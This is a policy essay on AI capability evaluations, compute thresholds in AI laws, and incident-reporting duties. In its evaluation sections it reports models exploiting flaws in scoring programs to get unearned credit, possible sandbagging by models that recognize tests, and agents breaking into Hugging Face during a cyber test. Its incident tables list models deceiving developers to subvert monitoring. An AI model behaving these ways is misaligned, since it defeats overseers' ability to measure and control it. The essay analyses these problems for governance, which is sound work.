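Fable 5's biology filter shows how much of a classifier a developer may have to redo. Anthropic had filtered questions about biological weapons for more than a year, but it judged that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant help that was not available elsewhere. So it launched the model with a filter that sent almost all biology questions to a less capable model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 7, 2026) reports that Anthropic then spent several weeks rewriting the constitution with expert advice, updating the training data, retraining the classifier and checking that it still caught dangerous requests. In Anthropic's tests, biology questions went to the weaker model about 85% less often. Fable 5 still blocked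 professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design.

The duty to screen for help with weapons also survived this change. So did the core of the content policy, since requests for help making a weapon are forbidden whichever model receives them. The edges of the policy were less stable, because how much ordinary biology a developer should block depends on what the model could add to it.

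The old training data were still usable, but they lacked examples for the redrawn boundary. Thresholds and test results carry over least well. A threshold balances missed harm against wrongful blocks for particular users and a particular model, and a more capable model makes each miss more harmful. Even the fallback model must be reassessed with each release, because the arrangement is safe only while that model can't give dangerous help itself. When Anthropic redeployed Fable 5, it sent blocked cyber requests to Opus 4.8, and by August it was sending blocked biology requests to Opus 5.

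## Capability evaluations

Developers run capability evaluations to find out what their models can do. They need this information to decide which biology questions to block and which older model can safely answer them. A particular test can go out of date within months, but developers still need to test each new model.

### From a threat to a decision

An evaluation starts from a threat model, a description of who might cause what harm and how. For example, criminals with little technical skill might use an AI model to take over company networks. Evaluators choose tasks that the criminals would need the model to do, such as finding a flaw in a server and using it to steal a password. They then try to get the model's best performance, which is called elicitation, by giving it good tools, clear instructions and plenty of time. They may also use a version that doesn't refuse. Finally, the developer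 compares the model's score with a threshold. If the score is below the threshold, the developer can release the model with its usual safeguards. Otherwise the developer needs to strengthen the safeguards, restrict access or delay the release.

A model that can't break into a single server can't take over a network, because taking over a network requires breaking into servers. But a model that breaks into a single server on every attempt may or may not be able to string together 30 such steps, and evaluators need a harder test to find out.

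A low score can rule out a danger if attackers would need the tested skill and the evaluators got the model's best performance. A near-perfect score means the test is saturated, which doesn't establish that the model is dangerous.

Many tests cited in debates about AI safety are capability benchmarks, which measure safety only indirectly. A programming benchmark, for example, measures a skill that attackers and a bank's software department both need. It doesn't measure whether the model would misuse the skill, whether a filter would stop a criminal from using it, or whether the victim would notice the attack in time.

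### METR's time horizons

METR prioritizes evaluations that bear on the risks of AI systems acting on their own. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced its best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing without help. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

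METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results, which can take this form:

p(t) = σ(β · (log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, p(t) is the model's chance of success, and β is how sharply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the horizon. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks around that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

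The curve gives a usable number only if the model often fails at long tasks. If it solves nearly every task, the data don't show where its success rate would drop to 50%, and many large values of h fit about equally well. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. On May 8, after the enlarged suite had been in use for 14 weeks, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

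Even below the ceiling, the figures were rough. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for errors in the human times might cut the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but it couldn't rule out no change or a cut as large as 60%. Horizons also depend heavily on the kind of work. A January note by METR (2026) put them 40 to 100 times lower for computer tasks that rely on vision than for software tasks.

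Critics pointed out that a developer could raise its score without making its model much better. According to *How to game the METR plot*, leading models in 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. The topics of those tasks were public, so a company could train on similar material, even by accident. One reader replied that the exponential trend was also supported by six years of earlier results and by other datasets. That is a good defense of the trend, but a developer deciding whether to release a model needs a reliable score for that particular model.

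Cheating causes a further problem when there are so few long tasks. A model may exploit a flaw in the scoring program and get credit for work it hasn't done. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a suite's longest tasks, and succeeds honestly in 40, cheats successfully in 20 and fails in 40. If the evaluators count cheating as success, the model's rate is 60% and its horizon is longer than these tasks. If they count it as failure, the rate is 40% and the horizon is shorter. If they leave out the 20 cheating attempts, the rate is 50%.

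METR searches for cheating with software and by hand, and several people review suspicious runs before it finalizes the scores. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for measuring what work the model can do, but it may understate the model's ability, because a model that took a shortcut might have been able to complete the task without one. Agents looking for shortcuts can also cause harm outside the test, as when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation in July 2026.

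### The November update

Early in the year, a METR employee wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that colleagues might struggle to create software tasks similar to the suite's that were hard enough to measure AI agents through the end of 2026. METR published a replacement suite on November 20, more than six months after its warning, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

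The new suite includes more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article. The main result, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites another news outlet, is that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months.

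At that rate, if a suite's longest tasks are four times as long as the best model's horizon, newer models' horizons will match them in about seven months. Longer tasks are also expensive to prepare. If three professionals each attempt a 40-hour task, METR must pay for 120 hours of work to get one point on its scale.

Models did much worse on the open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results can reassure people, as the software tasks no longer can, because a system that can't design a useful evaluation can't yet take over all of the kind of research METR does. But human experts had to grade the designs, which is slower than running a scoring program, and the results depend on who the experts are.

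Ramez Naam, a critic of fast AI forecasts, thinks even the software figures are misleading. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published around the time of the update, he compares them with data from inside OpenAI and Google and concludes that AI systems can handle only much shorter tasks in real research. He attributes the gap to benchmark designers favoring tasks that a program can mark right or wrong, while real work is messier. This seems a strong objection to using time horizons as forecasts but a weaker one to using them for safety decisions, because if benchmark tasks are easier than real ones, a model that fails the benchmark is even less likely to manage the real work.

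Evaluators can also look at how a company uses its models. METR tried this at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. But in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Internal evidence doesn't saturate as a benchmark does, but outsiders can't check it or compare it between companies.

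### A simulated attack on a company network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has had to change the type of test it uses, as well as the questions, to keep up with models' hacking skills. It began in 2023 by questioning chatbots, then moved to capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

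Each exercise tests one skill, but a real attack needs many in a row. So AISI built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that an attacker takes over in 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all 10.

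Counting steps made the range useful for longer. If AISI had recorded only complete takeovers, every model before Mythos Preview would have scored zero, and nobody could have told from the scores that Opus 4.6 had completed half the steps.

Within weeks, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos also finished AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier version had never finished it. AISI noted that later versions of the same model can change its estimates noticeably, so a developer that tests only the first version may miss a large gain.

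The range can still distinguish a model that finishes six times from one that finishes three times, but it can no longer support the claim that leading models are unable to take over a small, poorly defended network once they have access. The range has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it never tested whether models can take over an actively defended network. AISI concluded that undefended ranges would soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models, and it plans ranges with monitoring and real-time responses. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) also calls for active defenders, but warns that such tests cost much more and depend on how good the defenders are. Differences between defenders could make results hard to compare from one year to the next.

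AISI's shorter exercises also became too easy to measure the full ability of some models. AISI uses them to calculate an 80% time horizon, but only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed the limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

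AISI deliberately sets the token limit low, at 2.5 million. Without it, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The limit keeps the trend measurable and comparable over several years, which helps governments plan their defenses. But an attacker can use more tokens, so a developer shouldn't decide whether a model is safe to release based on its score under this limit.

Estimates of how fast the tests will go out of date have also changed quickly. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even that trend. Someone designing a test in November to last a year would have allowed for models to handle tasks 2.8 times as long, rather than the 5.9 times implied by the February estimate.

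### Biology

For biological weapons, different kinds of evidence conflict. Question sets make models look very capable. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting and colleagues, April 2025) has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists, who could search the internet, averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialties. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of the experts. Even when it was published, the test could be used to rank models but not to show that the leading ones were low-risk.

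A laboratory trial found much less benefit from AI. Hong and colleagues (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026) gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Some could use AI models, and the others had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group.

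These percentages represent about four and five people, so the trial couldn't have detected a modest effect on completion. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant. The trial ran in the summer of 2025, and by the time its results came out in February 2026, developers had released several stronger models. Trials with human participants will probably always have this problem, because recruiting people, supervising them and analyzing the results takes longer than a model stays in the lead.

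Developers have mostly acted on the more worrying evidence. Bengio and colleagues note that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices trying to develop biological weapons. Anthropic went further, judging that Fable 5 could help a malicious user.

These findings are more compatible than they seem. A model can answer questions about a failed experiment better than a virologist, and a beginner who reads the answer can still contaminate the sample. The main disagreement is about how much of the difficulty of building a weapon lies in hands-on skill, and how many of the people who might try already have that skill. The novice trial has little bearing on whether a model could help a trained biologist with one obscure step.

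The choice of test could determine whether a legal duty applies. If a statute had required special safeguards once a model outscored experts on a virology question set, the duty would have applied by April 2025. If the duty had instead depended on proof from a randomized trial that novices do better with the model, this trial wouldn't have triggered it.

### How long the tests lasted

A test can also turn out to have been faulty from the start. OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 as a checked set of 500 real programming problems, and developers widely used it to compare models. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. It also found that some of the benchmark's problems had been in leading models' training data. Faulty checks make a model look weaker and leaked problems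 make it look stronger, so the old scores are hard to correct.

| Test | Launch | When it stopped being informative | Interval | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's original time-horizon suite | March 2025 | January 2026, when METR enlarged it | 10 months | Too few long tasks |
| METR's enlarged suite | January 2026 | May 2026, for horizons above 16 hours | 14 weeks | Too few long tasks |
| AISI's 32-step range | Early 2026 | April 2026, for ruling out attacks on undefended networks | Under four months | A model finished it |
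| Virology Capabilities Test | April 2025 | At launch, for ruling out expert-level knowledge | None | The best model already beat most experts |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | February 2026 | 18 months | Faulty checks and leaked problems |

The dates for AISI's range start at its publication, but AISI may have used it privately before then. The end dates depend on what each evaluation is used to measure. In June, METR's enlarged suite could still measure a model with a three-hour horizon, and the virology test can still compare two models' knowledge of virology.

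These tests are also a skewed sample, because they are well known partly for having gone out of date. Other tests have lasted longer, and a test that models can't yet attempt may last for years. But the tests in the table are among those that governments and developers relied on most, and none of them stayed fully informative for two years.

### Models that recognize tests

A low score on a capability test is reassuring only if the model performed as well as it could. As models get better at telling tests from real use, they could do badly on capability tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. They could also act more carefully in tests of behavior than they would with real users. Bengio and colleagues warn that, as a result, dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

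Harder questions don't solve this problem, because a model that recognizes an easy test as a test may recognize a hard one too. The problem affects low scores much more than high ones. A model can hide a skill it has, but if it breaks into a server and the evaluators can rule out cheating, it clearly has the skill.

Evaluators can make tests look more like ordinary work, for example by copying the clutter of a real office network. They can also train a copy of the model on similar tasks and check whether its score rises by more than the training should explain. A third method is to search the model's written reasoning for signs that it has recognized a test. But such signs may not appear in the reasoning, especially with a less monitorable model such as Astra. The same score on the same test could therefore be weaker evidence about a new model than about an older one.

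### Better elicitation

Old results can also come to understate what a model can do, because people learn to get more out of the same model. The computing power a model uses while it works has a large effect. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI far more tokens than usual on five benchmarks. They also let the models summarize earlier work when the context window filled up, and submit answers repeatedly.

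| Benchmark | Usual token limit | New limit | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

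The gains on Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. Still, the table shows that evaluators can't correct an old score by adding a standard amount, because using more than 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference on the medical benchmark.

On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts also raised the success rate more when models knew whether their answers were right (25.2 points) than when they didn't (9.3 points). A hacker usually gets this kind of feedback, since a break-in either works or fails. Somebody trying to grow a virus has to wait days for it and may misread the result. A good evaluation would therefore allow different amounts of feedback for the two threats.

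Newer models tend to make better use of a large token budget. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving early as the budget grew, while later models generally kept improving. In AISI's capture-the-flag results, which McFadyen and colleagues also examined, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens per attempt. If evaluators keep using the same small budget, their scores will increasingly understate what the newest models can do. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores across a range of budgets and comparing model generations at equal budgets.

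The experiments used simple, general methods, so a determined user could probably get more capability out of a model. A developer that tested a model in March may need to test it again in September, even if it hasn't changed the model, because users will have better tools by then. A law that required an evaluation only before release would not require the second test.

### A duty that names no test

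Legislators can still require developers to test models for dangerous abilities by current methods, without saying which test to use. Schuett and colleagues cite a requirement to evaluate models under a named protocol as an example of a specific rule. If a legislature had named METR's suite in January 2026, developers would have had to keep using it even after METR called the suite's results for the strongest models unreliable. A general duty would have let them switch to another test, and the EU's AI Act already requires evaluations in general terms.

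Under principle-based rules, a developer could choose an easy threat model, a small token budget or a test it expects its model to fail. A regulator would then have to prove that the methods weren't current, which is harder than checking whether a company ran a named test. Schuett and colleagues accept that principles give developers less certainty and cost more to enforce. They still recommend starting with principles, but only with close oversight by regulators and third parties, and they expect the requirements to become more specific as regulators learn more.

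A statute could limit the developer's choices without naming a test. It could require the developer to publish its threat model, token budget and elicitation method, and to explain why a model's failure on the chosen tasks would rule out the harm. When tests are saturated and none can rule out a dangerous ability, the statute could require the developer to act by default as if the model has it. Several companies did roughly this for biology in 2025. This default would give developers a reason to pay for harder tests, because a harmless model that scores highly on an easy test would otherwise need costly safeguards.

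In biology, where even a trial with 153 people was inconclusive, the default could also force developers to restrict useful models for years because nobody could prove them harmless. Legislators who worry more about weapons than about lost research may accept that, but they should limit the default to the most severe harms. Any duty to use current methods also depends on somebody developing them. METR needed more than six months to replace its task suite, and a better-worded statute wouldn't have sped up that work.

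## Compute thresholds written into statute

A law that requires capability evaluations also has to specify which models developers must evaluate. The EU, California, New York and Illinois all use a threshold based on the amount of computation used to train a model. The threshold isn't itself a safeguard, but a developer whose models all fall below it may not have to implement any of the safeguards the law requires.

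### Counting training compute

The standard estimate of the number of operations needed to train a language model is

C ≈ 6 · N · D

Here N is the number of parameters (mostly weights) and D is the number of tokens in the training text. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to predict the next token. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

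Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations. That is 3.6 times the EU's threshold of 10^25, but 36% of California's threshold of 10^26. The same model would reach California's threshold if trained on about 42 trillion tokens.

The estimate also depends on the model's design. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token. If this one used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters, the estimate would fall to 3.6 × 10^24, below both thresholds.

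Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, also describe a hardware-based method, which multiplies the number of chips by how long they ran and how fast they worked. In an example from the European Commission's guidelines, cited in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, a developer uses 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s to perform 6.5 × 10^23 operations. That implies about 4.9 × 10^14 operations per second per chip, roughly half of the chip's advertised maximum. Outsiders usually have to guess this fraction, as well as the number of chips and hours, so their estimates can be badly wrong.

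The formula covers only the first stage of training. When governments began using compute thresholds, later stages took about 1% of the total. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts their share at 10% to 20% by mid-2025. California's SB 53 doesn't mention computation used to generate synthetic training data. If a developer spent 9 × 10^25 operations on training and 2 × 10^25 on synthetic data, lawyers could argue either way about whether the model was over the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask whether a developer should count the same work twice when a training run fails and restarts from an earlier point.

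### Why lawmakers chose compute

For a given type of model, more training compute usually means more capability. Toner and Fist, who summarized a series of workshops on defining frontier AI, add that compute is fairly easy to define, measure and verify. A high threshold also exempts small companies automatically, because they can't afford training runs that large.

Another advantage of compute is that a developer can estimate it before training begins, but can't measure a model's capabilities until there is a model to test. *Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls compute the most suitable metric currently available for identifying models that deserve further scrutiny. That claim is modest and still fairly convincing. A threshold based on test scores would depend on tests that go out of date within months. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who oppose compute thresholds,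 concede that nobody has found a better property of models to use. They also warn that developers would have a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities if those capabilities triggered the legal duties.

The weakness of compute thresholds is that they use compute as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for risk. Bullock and colleagues (2024) warn in *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* that definitions built on several layers of proxies are especially likely to drift from their purpose.

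### How the two numbers became law

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced the 10^26 threshold in October 2023. The threshold was to apply to the order's reporting duties until the Department of Commerce wrote a more detailed definition. The most capable models of the period had used 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer, so it was meant to cover the next generation. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower.

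By the time President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, California legislators had copied its general threshold, a placeholder, into SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. They used it again in SB 53, which became law. New York's RAISE Act had a similar threshold, and in March 2026 the state replaced its definition with California's wording. Illinois also put the threshold in its statutory definition, and a bipartisan draft in the US House of Representatives used it too, according to Maldonado in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*.

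The EU's AI Act originally regulated AI systems by their use, and lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared, according to CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank. Under Article 51 (ai-act-law.eu), a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and its developer then has extra duties to manage systemic risk.

The developer can try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using evidence such as benchmark scores and the number of users. A badly chosen threshold therefore does less harm in the EU than in California, where a model trained with 10^26 operations or fewer is outside the definition however capable it is. But each rebuttal or designation requires evidence and staff time.

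### What weakened the proxy

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If the amount required halved every year, matching a model that took 10^26 operations to train in 2023 would take 1.25 × 10^25 in 2026. DeepSeek's V4 Pro roughly matched GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index, but its estimated training compute was below even the EU's threshold.

Training compute doesn't always rise from one model to the next. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI probably used less for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which had come out about five months earlier. This is an outside estimate, because OpenAI hasn't published either figure. If it is right, a threshold set between the two amounts would have covered the older, weaker model and missed its successor.

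Distillation makes the problem worse because a small model trained to imitate a large one gains much of its ability for a fraction of the computation. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) treats distillation as one of four gaps in the thresholds, along with fine-tuning, expanding an existing model and using more computation when the model answers questions. New York's original definition covered distilled models, but the state dropped that provision when it adopted California's wording. California's SB 53 counts the computation used in a model's original training run and later modifications, and training a separate "teacher" model doesn't clearly belong to either.

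Computation used for fine-tuning counts toward the threshold, but the law defines a frontier developer as someone who has personally used, or intends to use, enough computation to pass it. A company that downloads a very large open model and cheaply removes its refusals probably isn't a frontier developer. The final version of SB 1047 would have covered a fine-tuned version of a covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million, so it would also have missed cheap modifications.

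Training compute also leaves out the computation a model uses to answer. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, did better when it had longer to think. The much smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though it was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a developer can run dozens or hundreds of small models together, and each would count separately. A statute could count both training and answering compute, but the total would then depend on how many customers a model had, so a popular homework helper might pass the threshold before a dangerous model with few users.

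Thresholds cover more and more models that are no longer near the frontier. Grok 3 was the first model to pass 10^26 operations, in February 2025. Maldonado cites Epoch AI projections of about 30 notable models above that level by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. In Europe, Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 in the coming months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

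Changing a compute threshold can't exclude weaker models without also missing some capable ones. If the EU raised its threshold to 10^26 to exclude weaker models, GPT-5 would probably fall below it too. California could lower its threshold far enough to cover DeepSeek V4 Pro, but the law would then also cover many much less capable models.

SB 1047's drafters tried to catch efficient models in the May 2024 version by also covering any model likely to perform as well as one trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. Because the comparison was fixed to 2024, this test would have covered more and more ordinary models as the field advanced. The drafters tried to correct that in the final version by replacing the test with the $100 million cost floor, but this would have excluded cheap models even if they were dangerous.

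### Who can change the definition

| Law or bill | Who can change the definition | What they can change | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission, by delegated act | The threshold, plus additional benchmarks and indicators | In force, apparently unchanged |
| California SB 53 | Legislature, after yearly recommendations | Anything | In force, first recommendations due by January 1, 2027 |
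| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Secretary of Energy proposes, Congress enacts | The whole definition | Not enacted |
| SB 1047, final version | A state agency, from 2027 | The number of operations only | Vetoed |
| Executive Order 14110 | Department of Commerce | All the technical conditions | Revoked |

Of the laws in force, the EU's has the quickest procedure for changing its threshold. Under Article 51, the Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. It does this through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects, normally within three months.

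The Commission has been slow to use this power. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in July 2025 that it would brief member states in September on plans for an update. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025) reports that independent experts who had helped draft the EU's code of practice also called for an increase. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that the Commission listed a review among its priorities for 2026. By April, the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, and it doesn't appear to have adopted one since.

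California's procedure is formally weaker because the Department of Technology can only advise. In its recommendations, the department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can check the result. Those criteria favor compute or revenue over capability tests, even though a capability test might identify the frontier more accurately.

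U.S. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed a stricter procedure in their bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would make developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations take part in a federal testing program. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition by rule, but it would take effect only after a joint resolution approving it had been "enacted into law". Both houses would have to pass the resolution and the president sign it, or Congress override a veto, which is hardly easier than amending the statute, although a ready-made proposal might save Congress some drafting. Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists the bill's last action as its referral to a Senate committee in September 2025.

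None of these procedures seems to have changed a threshold in force. New York did rewrite its definition, but it did so by amending the statute, and the change brought the definition closer to California's rather than making it more current.

Giving a US agency the power to update the compute threshold would help, but less than it might seem. Bullock and colleagues note that federal rulemaking can take from several months to several years. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, courts also no longer have to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. An agency with explicit authority to reset the threshold could probably do so, but might not be able to switch to a different measure.

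In the 1990s, American export controls defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary computers soon reached the threshold, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself stopped being useful, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best. If training compute also stops being a useful measure, the power to replace it will matter more than the power to adjust the threshold.

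### Covering companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would decide which companies the law covers based on the companies themselves. Their sample wording would cover a developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They compare this with finance, where regulators often supervise institutions because financial products change quickly and can become risky after sale.

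Frontier companies change less often than their models, and legislators can follow research spending more easily than training methods. A covered company would also have to manage risks that don't come from any single model, such as theft of a valuable algorithm. It couldn't avoid a duty by calling a major change a minor update, because the law could require regular disclosures about all of its models.

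Companies might split their spending among subsidiaries to stay below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan think regulators could deal with this by treating companies under common control as one, as banking law does. SB 53 already does this for revenue, applying its strictest duties only to frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

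However, SB 53 considers revenue only for developers whose models exceed the compute threshold. A company with $10 billion in revenue would have no duties under its safety rules if its best model took 6.6 × 10^25 operations to train. A well-funded start-up with a model above the threshold but no sales would have to report incidents and publish basic information, though it would not have to publish a frontier AI framework. A trigger based on research spending would cover both companies if they spent enough.

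A spending threshold also goes out of date, because $1 billion will buy a different amount of research in 2030. But it will probably need revision less often than a compute threshold, and a statute could tie it to inflation.

A legislature could combine the approaches by covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year or trains a model above 10^26 operations. This would include a large company with an efficient model and a smaller one with an exceptionally large training run. It would still miss a small developer that reached dangerous capabilities cheaply. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that they have no very good answer for how governments should regulate serious risks from models behind the frontier.

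## Incident reporting

SB 53 and the RAISE Act also use the compute threshold to determine who must report serious incidents to the authorities. A duty to report incidents has five parts: who must report, what counts as an incident, who receives the report, how soon it is due, and what happens afterwards. Most of these can stay the same when a new model comes out. The list of what counts as an incident is the hardest part to write in advance, because new models can cause accidents that older ones couldn't. In July 2026, two companies disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organizations, and California's list probably didn't cover any of the break-ins.

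### Recipients, deadlines and penalties

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires every developer above the compute threshold to report incidents, whatever its revenue. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in March 2026, copies most of California's wording, as does the *FRONTIER Act*, Representative Jay Obernolte's bill in the U.S. House, in its text dated July 22, 2026. The EU's code of practice applies to the developers that sign it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, has summarized the code's reporting rules.

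| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | FRONTIER Act | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | In force from January 2027 | Bill | Voluntary |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Relevant authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours after a reasonable belief | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
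| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million per violation per day | None for ignoring the code itself |

All three American texts shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. None of these deadlines depends on which model was involved.

The penalties differ more than the table shows. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* gives California's maximum as $1 million per violation, while the FRONTIER Act would count each day of a continuing violation separately. A report filed 30 days late could therefore cost a developer up to $30 million under the federal bill. New York's penalty clause names only large frontier developers, so a start-up with a frontier model would have to report incidents but apparently couldn't be fined for failing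 to.

A report to California must give the date of the incident, a short description, why it qualifies for reporting, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Signatories to the EU code must report more, including the chain of events, the harm, the corrective actions and the root cause. They must also send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The root cause may become harder to find with newer models, since developers rely partly on a model's written reasoning to work out why it acted as it did.

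California's Office of Emergency Services must review developers' incident reports and may pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. The law, as published on the legal research site Counsel Stack, exempts the reports from public-records requests. From January 2027, the office must publish an anonymized summary once a year. That schedule suits legislators but is slow for engineers at other companies. At the pace of 2024 to 2026, the leading model changes about seven times a year, so a warning about one model's behavior could arrive after several newer models had behaved the same way.

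The Future of Life Institute compared company practices and found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

### What counts as an incident

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act list the same four kinds of "critical safety incident". The FRONTIER Act keeps the list but drops two of its conditions.

| Event | SB 53 and RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act |
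|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or takes a frontier model's weights without authorization | Counts only if it results in death or bodily injury | Always counts |
| A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm | Counts | Counts |
| The developer loses control of a frontier model | Counts only if it causes death or bodily injury | Always counts |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | Counts if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, except in a test designed to elicit the behavior | Same |

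In all three texts, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level or otherwise unavailable help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. (The federal bill adds help with cyber weapons.)

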